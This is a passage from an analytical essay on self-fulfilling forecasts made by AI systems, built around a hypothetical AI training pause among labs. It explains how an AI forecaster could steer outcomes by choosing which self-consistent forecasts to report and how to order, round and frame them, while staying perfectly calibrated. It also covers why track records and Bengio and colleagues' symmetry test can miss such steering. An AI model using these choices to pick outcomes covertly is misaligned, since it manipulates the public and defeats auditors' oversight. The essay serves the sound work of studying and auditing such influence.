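Taylor suggests being more flexible about the number of scenarios and giving the public some guidance on how likely each is. That works for energy prices, which don't respond to the Bank's probabilities, but it is harder for the training pause. Suppose the system announces a 70% chance that the labs will settle at 0.2 and a 30% chance that they will settle at 0.8. Readers can combine these into an overall risk of 0.38. If the labs react to that as they would to an ordinary forecast, the risk falls to 0.29, and the published weights are wrong. The safety agency can still use weights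 of its own, since the labs won't react to them.

### Trust after a miss

A forecaster who admits uncertainty may also keep more of readers' trust when a forecast turns out wrong. McMahon and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 1,600 people in the UK. Participants predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast, learned that it had been wrong, and then saw an updated one. They could revise their predictions at each step.

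| Stage | Predictions within half a point of the central bank's, two years ahead |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After learning that it had missed | 65% |
| After seeing the updated forecast | 84% |

Some participants saw the bank's forecast as a single path and others as a fan chart. At first, those who saw the fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points farther from the bank's forecast. After a large, unexpected rise in inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the most damaging kind of miss, they were about 0.25 points closer to it than those who had seen a single path. The updated forecast made this advantage too small to detect reliably.

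Inflation in this experiment came from a simulation the researchers had run beforehand, so the participants' predictions had no effect on it. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* reports a laboratory experiment closer to the training pause, in which groups of participants predicted inflation and their expectations helped determine it. Forecasts that showed a spread of outcomes led to larger prediction errors and made the central bank's projections less credible than forecasts that showed a single path. Participants also trusted the projections less when they made predictions alone and didn't need to guess what others would do. The study concludes that projections work mainly by coordinating people's expectations.

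This is the best evidence that reporting a set has a real drawback. If the labs use the system's forecast to guess what the other labs will do, "0.20 to 0.80" gives them much less to agree on than "0.2" would. They might even settle on the midpoint, which is the tipping point. But if the system announced 0.2 because of its calming effect, it would be choosing the outcome. A government that wants the labs to expect 0.2 can try to create that expectation openly, through a commitment that the labs can inspect and the public can debate.

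## Whether choosing what to show brings influence back

A system that reports several forecasts for the training pause no longer settles the outcome by naming one number. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the report:

- which self-consistent forecasts to list, and whether the unstable one at 0.5 counts
- what order to put them in, and what to call them
- how finely to round them
- which baseline to use (0.35 for a secret answer or 0.45 for an open refusal)
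- how to word the question in the first place

Any of these choices can change what readers do, even if every number in the report is correct.

### Leaving out one forecast

Take the small safety agency, which can pay 40 for inspections to avoid a loss of 100 if a lab breaks the pause. Its decision depends on which two of the three forecasts it sees:

| Forecasts shown | Average loss without inspections | Largest regret if it inspects | Largest regret if it doesn't | Better choice by either measure |
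|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 40 | inspect |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 10 | don't inspect |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 65 | 0 | 40 | inspect |

Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 reverses the decision under both equal weights and least regret. (The worst-case rule still favors inspections, because a loss of 50 is more than their cost of 40.)

The labs see the same report. If they act on the midpoint, "0.2 or 0.8" leads to a risk of 0.50, and "0.2 or 0.5" leads to a risk of 0.275. The omission therefore changes the risk as well as the agency's opinion of it. The agency that skips its inspections after reading the shorter list is right to do so, since 0.275 is below its break-even point of 0.4, and so nobody has an obvious reason to complain afterwards.

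An omission can also come from a rule that sounds neutral. For example, "List the two self-consistent forecasts nearest the no-answer baseline" gives exactly 0.2 and 0.5 when the baseline is 0.45. Checking for self-consistency doesn't help, because at that baseline the range from 0.20 to 0.50 meets even Heitzig's strong condition.

### Order, rounding and the baseline

Order matters if readers give more weight to the first number. Suppose the labs put 55% of the weight on the first number and 45% on the second. Reporting "0.2 or 0.8" then has the same effect as announcing 0.47 and leads to a risk of 0.44, while "0.8 or 0.2" has the same effect as announcing 0.53 and leads to a risk of 0.56. Even with this slight bias, swapping the order changes the risk by 12 percentage points, because the labs react so strongly near the tipping point. Real readers might favor the first number less than this,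 or favor the last one instead, so the Predictor has to estimate how they will react to the report exactly as it will appear.

The order and labels of the forecasts can mislead too. If the report lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in ascending order, the tipping point is in the middle, where many readers will look for the central forecast. Calling 0.2 "the pause holds" and 0.8 "the pause collapses" is wrong because each forecast leaves a one-in-five chance of the opposite. Bold wording may also reach more people. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen cites the economist Diane Coyle's remark that confident, extreme statements catch the public eye more than nuanced ones do. Her remark is an observation about economists, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a forecaster's phrasing partly determines the forecast's influence.

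Rounding can change a close decision. The minimal range of 0.20 to 0.45 has a midpoint of 0.325. If the system rounds the ends outward to the nearest tenth, the range becomes 0.2 to 0.5 and the midpoint becomes 0.35. An agency that follows the midpoint and whose inspections cost 34 would skip them if it saw the minimal range but pay for them if it saw the rounded one.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. The minimal range is 0.20 to 0.45 if the baseline is the open refusal and 0.20 to 0.35 if it is the secret answer. If inspections cost 40, an agency that uses the worst-case rule will inspect given the first range, because it could lose 45, but not given the second, because it could lose only 35.

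### Why a good record can't reveal the choice

Suppose three systems each forecast 1,000 separate training pauses, all with the same reaction curve. One always announces 0.2 and another always 0.8. The third announces 0.2 for 500 pauses where its goals favor the pause holding, and 0.8 for 500 where they favor it failing.

| System | Expected breaches | Breach rate after "0.2" | Breach rate after "0.8" | Average Brier penalty |
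|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 200 | 20% | never announced | 0.16 |
| Always 0.8 | 800 | never announced | 80% | 0.16 |
| Picks the outcome it prefers | 500 | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |

All three systems are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts indicate. The third looks the most skillful on a common test, which compares a forecaster's penalty with the penalty for forecasting the overall breach rate every time. For each of the first two systems, the two penalties are equal, so the system appears to have no skill. For the third, the overall rate is 50%, so forecasting it every time would give a penalty of 0.25, and the system's own penalty is 36% lower. This makes the system appear able to identify which pauses are fragile, but its own forecasts made them fragile.

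*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes mistakes like this as "errors without error signals". People investigate when a forecast fails, but a self-fulfilling forecast comes true. In one of the article's examples, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The prediction may well have been sound, but no one can tell from the death whether it was. The article considers forecasts one at a time. A system that can choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts is even harder to catch, because whichever one it chooses will come true.

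To detect a preference, an auditor needs to know which forecasts the system rejected. Suppose the log covers ten questions, each with two stable forecasts, and the system always announced the one that suited its developer. If it had been equally likely to choose either, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The auditor can run this test without knowing any of the outcomes, but only if the Scaffold recorded every stable forecast it found.

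### What each selection rule leaves open

Developers could prevent such tailoring by fixing a selection rule before any question arrives. The main proposals give very different reports for the training pause:

| Rule | Report | Risk after announcing it | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted harm | 0.2 | 0.20 | what counts as harm |
| Least commitment, read as greatest uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.50 | how to divide up the outcomes |
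| Smallest strongly self-consistent range | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.26 | what "no answer" means |
| Even-handed range | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 | whether to prefer full coverage to a short answer |
| Every risk that any answer could produce | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.50 | almost nothing |
| The asker's choice | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | the number chosen | who gets to ask |

Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria but don't insist on a particular one. Some of the criteria they accept can't separate the three forecasts, such as how closely a candidate satisfies the self-consistency equation, which 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all satisfy exactly. They also allow the Scaffold to prefer the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the harm is a breach, that candidate is 0.2. But if the designers are more afraid that a long pause will let a less careful rival overtake the labs, and they name that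 as the harm, the same criterion would choose 0.8.

Bengio and colleagues accept that defining harm is a difficult moral question for people to settle. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is less reassuring when the definition is also used to break ties between forecasts, because it then affects how likely the pause is to hold. Their approach does have the advantage of putting the preference in writing, where an auditor can object to it.

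Fornasiere and colleagues want a choice that ignores consequences, and suggest picking the answer that "commits the least about the future". They don't define commitment, but one natural reading is to choose the forecast with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the outcomes are equally likely. A forecast of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits for 0.2 or 0.8. A forecaster following this rule would announce 0.5, which is the tipping point and the most fragile of the three.

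This reading also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the adviser asks about three outcomes: no breach, a breach by one lab, and a breach by several. If the two kinds of breach are equally likely, the entropies for total breach risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.92, 1.50 and 1.52 bits. Although nothing about the labs has changed, the least committal forecast is now 0.8.

Another reading is to stay as close as possible to what would happen without an answer. This also gives 0.5 if the baseline is the open refusal, but 0.2 and 0.5 are equally close if the baseline is the secret answer.

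Heitzig's rule is the most mechanical of the three. It reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set, which is the least fixed point of his operator. He distinguishes a rule that gives the system nothing to select from one that treats all self-consistent forecasts alike, and his safety argument requires only the first. His minimal answer can therefore leave out 0.8 without giving the system any discretion. The designers must still choose between the minimal and the even-handed answer, a choice he calls a real modeling decision, and between plain ranges and more complicated sets. They must also choose a baseline, and the whole report can change abruptly when the baseline crosses the tipping point.

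The system could try to avoid choosing what to show by reporting every risk that any announcement would produce, which for the training pause is 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig calls this "free-but-useless". The report is also partly false once announced. If readers adopt its lowest number, 0.10, the risk becomes 0.15, and if they adopt its highest, 0.90, the risk becomes 0.85. However they read the report, the risk is never below 0.15 or above 0.85, although the reported range includes such risks.

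The remaining option is to let the asker choose. The system could privately show the adviser all three forecasts and let her decide which to publish, but if she works for a lab that wants to resume training, she has a reason to publish 0.8. A milder version gives readers conditional statements, such as "if you exercise, you will live longer", and lets them decide what to do. According to *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025), Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard recommend this for scientific models.

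Ortmann replies that it works for a patient, who controls whether she exercises, but not for depositors. Suppose an economist correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls that share. If people hear the warning often enough, they may become so anxious that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run, so the statement is no longer true. The labs are in the same position as the depositors.

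### A symmetry test for the Predictor

These rules limit the Scaffold, but a Predictor with its own preferences could still distort the numbers the Scaffold uses. Bengio and colleagues try to rule this out with a property called consequence-invariance. The property concerns ways of relabeling possible futures without changing the past or any probability in the prior, which describes the model's assumptions before it receives any data. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabeling, it gives the same answer to a question and to its relabeled version.

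Their example is the marker that steps left or right along a line, where any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent. The two directions work the same way, so mirroring the line is a valid relabeling. It swaps right with left, position 3 with position −3, and an announced probability q with 1 − q. If the Predictor gives a 0.7 chance of a step right at position 3, it must give a 0.7 chance of a step left at −3. At position 0, which is its own mirror image, the Predictor must give each direction a 0.5 chance.

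In symbols, let b(z) be the forecast of a step to the right at position z, minus one half. The Predictor passes this mirror test only if

b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0.

Here are five ways to forecast, all of them self-consistent:

| Forecast of a step to the right | Effect on the marker | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 everywhere | no steering | yes |
| 3/4 everywhere | drifts right forever | no |
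| 3/4 below position 10, 1/4 above it | gathers around 10 | no |
| 3/4 below position 0, 1/4 above it, 1/2 at 0 | gathers around 0 | yes |
| 1/4 below position 0, 3/4 above it, 1/2 at 0 | moves away from 0 | yes |

The test catches the second and third patterns, which a calibration check would miss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't catch the fourth. A target in the exact center is symmetrical, so the Predictor can steer towards it and still pass. The fifth pattern is symmetrical too, because it pushes equally hard in both directions, so it also passes.

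The result also depends on the prior. The mirror image is a valid relabeling only because the example assumes that every possible announcement is equally likely at the start. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system always announcing 3/4, the mirror image would change the prior, and a Predictor that always announced 3/4 would pass. A second example avoids this assumption. The marker moves around a circle, and a random spin after the system goes into use sets its starting position. Rotating the circle changes only the random spin, so an invariant Predictor has to treat every position alike and can't steer towards any of them.

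The same idea applies to training. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, and one gets a better training score only because it leads to more steps to the right. If right and left swap places, the other Predictor should get the better score. An invariant score doesn't change under the swap, so it can't favor either Predictor for this reason. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of the finished Predictor, which will always make some lopsided errors. They concede that this is hard to check from the outside, because an auditor has to find a relabeling that exposes the problem. How much protection the requirement gives depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyze.

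The training pause may have few useful symmetries. Swapping a breach with an intact pause would mean also swapping everything that leads up to each, such as chip orders and hiring plans, while keeping every probability the same. Consequence-invariance therefore supports the claim that training gives the Predictor no reason to prefer a breach, but it can't show that a particular forecast of 0.2 or 0.8 is free of preference.

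### Influence without discretion

Suppose the Scaffold tosses a fair coin in public to decide whether to announce 0.2 or 0.8. Neither the system nor its developers can favor an outcome, but the coin still determines whether the risk is 20% or 80%, so the system's announcement has as much influence as if the system had chosen it.

Van Basshuysen offers a way to measure influence separately, which he calls performative power. It is how far a forecast moves events from what would have happened without it, and it depends on how many people the forecast reaches, whether they accept it and whether it matters to them. For the training pause, the reaction curve is on average about 27 percentage points away from the withheld forecast of 0.35, taken over all announcements from 0 to 1. For an obscure commentator who is free to say anything but can move the risk only between 0.34 and 0.36, the average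 distance is half a point.

Self-consistency doesn't remove this influence. As van Basshuysen notes, a self-consistent outcome usually differs from what would have happened with no forecast, so a forecaster who aims for one is steering the forecast's effects. He worries about forecasts and findings whose influence exceeds their quality, not about influence in itself. His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who linked public debt above 90% of national income to negative growth. Politicians around the world used the result to justify spending cuts. In 2013, Thomas Herndon and colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the paper. By then, similar results published by several other economists had added to its influence.

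A mechanical selection rule doesn't protect against an error like that, whether accidental or deliberate. Suppose an employee raises the estimated reaction curve for the training pause by 11 percentage points everywhere, capping it at 1. The self-consistent forecasts at 0.2 and 0.5 disappear, leaving only 1. A Scaffold that correctly follows the rule "announce the only self-consistent forecast" would then announce that a breach is certain. That announcement would raise the true risk to 0.90, so a breach would probably follow and seem to confirm the forecast. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that someone could design the prior or the data collection to steer the system's answers, a case their safety argument doesn't cover.

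Van Basshuysen suggests that scientists should answer for the quality of their forecasts and any harmful effects they can foresee. On this view, universities, journals, the press and political institutions should share responsibility for how much influence the forecasts gain, because scientists often can't control who listens to them. Epidemiologists, for example, could hardly have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. This division suits an AI company less well, because the company builds the forecaster, sells access to it and decides where its answers appear. It therefore has much of the control over reach that an epidemiologist lacks.

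### Whether a forecaster may steer on purpose

If some influence is unavoidable, a forecaster might as well use it for good. Ortmann traces the recent argument over this idea to models of the Covid-19 pandemic. Many models had predicted exponential growth in infections, but people changed their behavior and growth was often only linear. In 2021, van Basshuysen and three colleagues argued that changing people's behavior can count in a model's favor, even if it makes the predictions wrong. They compared the modelers to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. But they thought a model should get this credit only afterwards, and that nobody should build or choose a model in order to change behavior.

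Winsberg and Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Social distancing has drawbacks, and reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to make people comply decides that for them, while appearing only to report the science.

Ortmann takes this objection seriously and identifies four possible wrongs behind it. All four could apply to a system that announces 0.2 to keep the pause in place. The system would conceal its attempt to influence the labs and make a decision that belongs to governments. It would also present the risk as a fact about the labs when the risk depends on the announcement, and override anyone who thinks the pause should end.

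As a safeguard, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi proposes that a modeler's choices should not depend on which outcome the modeler thinks is better. Heitzig's rule meets this standard, but preferring the less harmful forecast does not. Ortmann objects that a scientist who can foresee harm and decides to ignore it has also made a moral choice. Self-consistent forecasts, which take people's reactions into account, aren't neutral either. Khosrowi points out that whoever chooses this kind of forecast also chooses the outcome that comes with it.

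Ortmann then defends deliberate steering in two situations. In the first, the forecaster has an open mandate, like a doctor advising a patient or an economist designing an auction for a government. Nobody is deceived about what the forecaster is doing, so the charge of paternalism fails. In the second, a model is already influencing events. The scientist can keep using it, say nothing or replace it, but each choice has effects that the people concerned never agreed to. He concludes that some paternalism is unavoidable in this situation, and therefore justified.

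His example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has endorsed it as a description of climate change. The philosopher Matthew Kopec worried that governments might conclude from the model that cutting emissions was pointless and keep polluting, which would make its prediction come true. Ortmann and Walter Veit proposed that, if Kopec was right, researchers should switch to more hopeful models, which the two considered compatible with the evidence.

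The point about silence is convincing, since an open refusal affects the labs too. But the conclusion goes too far, because the need for somebody to choose doesn't entitle the forecaster to choose alone or keep the reason secret. Ortmann mostly sets disclosure aside, partly because a summary for policymakers has no room for a long account of its own effects. A forecast about the pause needs only a sentence or two to explain its effects. The climate example also depends on the model having discouraged cooperation, which Kopec raised as a concern.

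*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a deliberate self-fulfilling prophecy needs at least some people not to notice what is happening, and that once everyone knows, the statement is no longer really a prediction. That seems right about the word "prediction", but an open announcement could still influence labs that would each keep the pause if the others did. Suppose the system reports that forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would each come true if the labs expected them, and recommends planning on 0.2 because a breach would be dangerous. Each lab then has some reason to expect the others to keep the pause. A lab that wants to resume training can dispute the recommendation, which would be much harder if the system had reported only 0.2.
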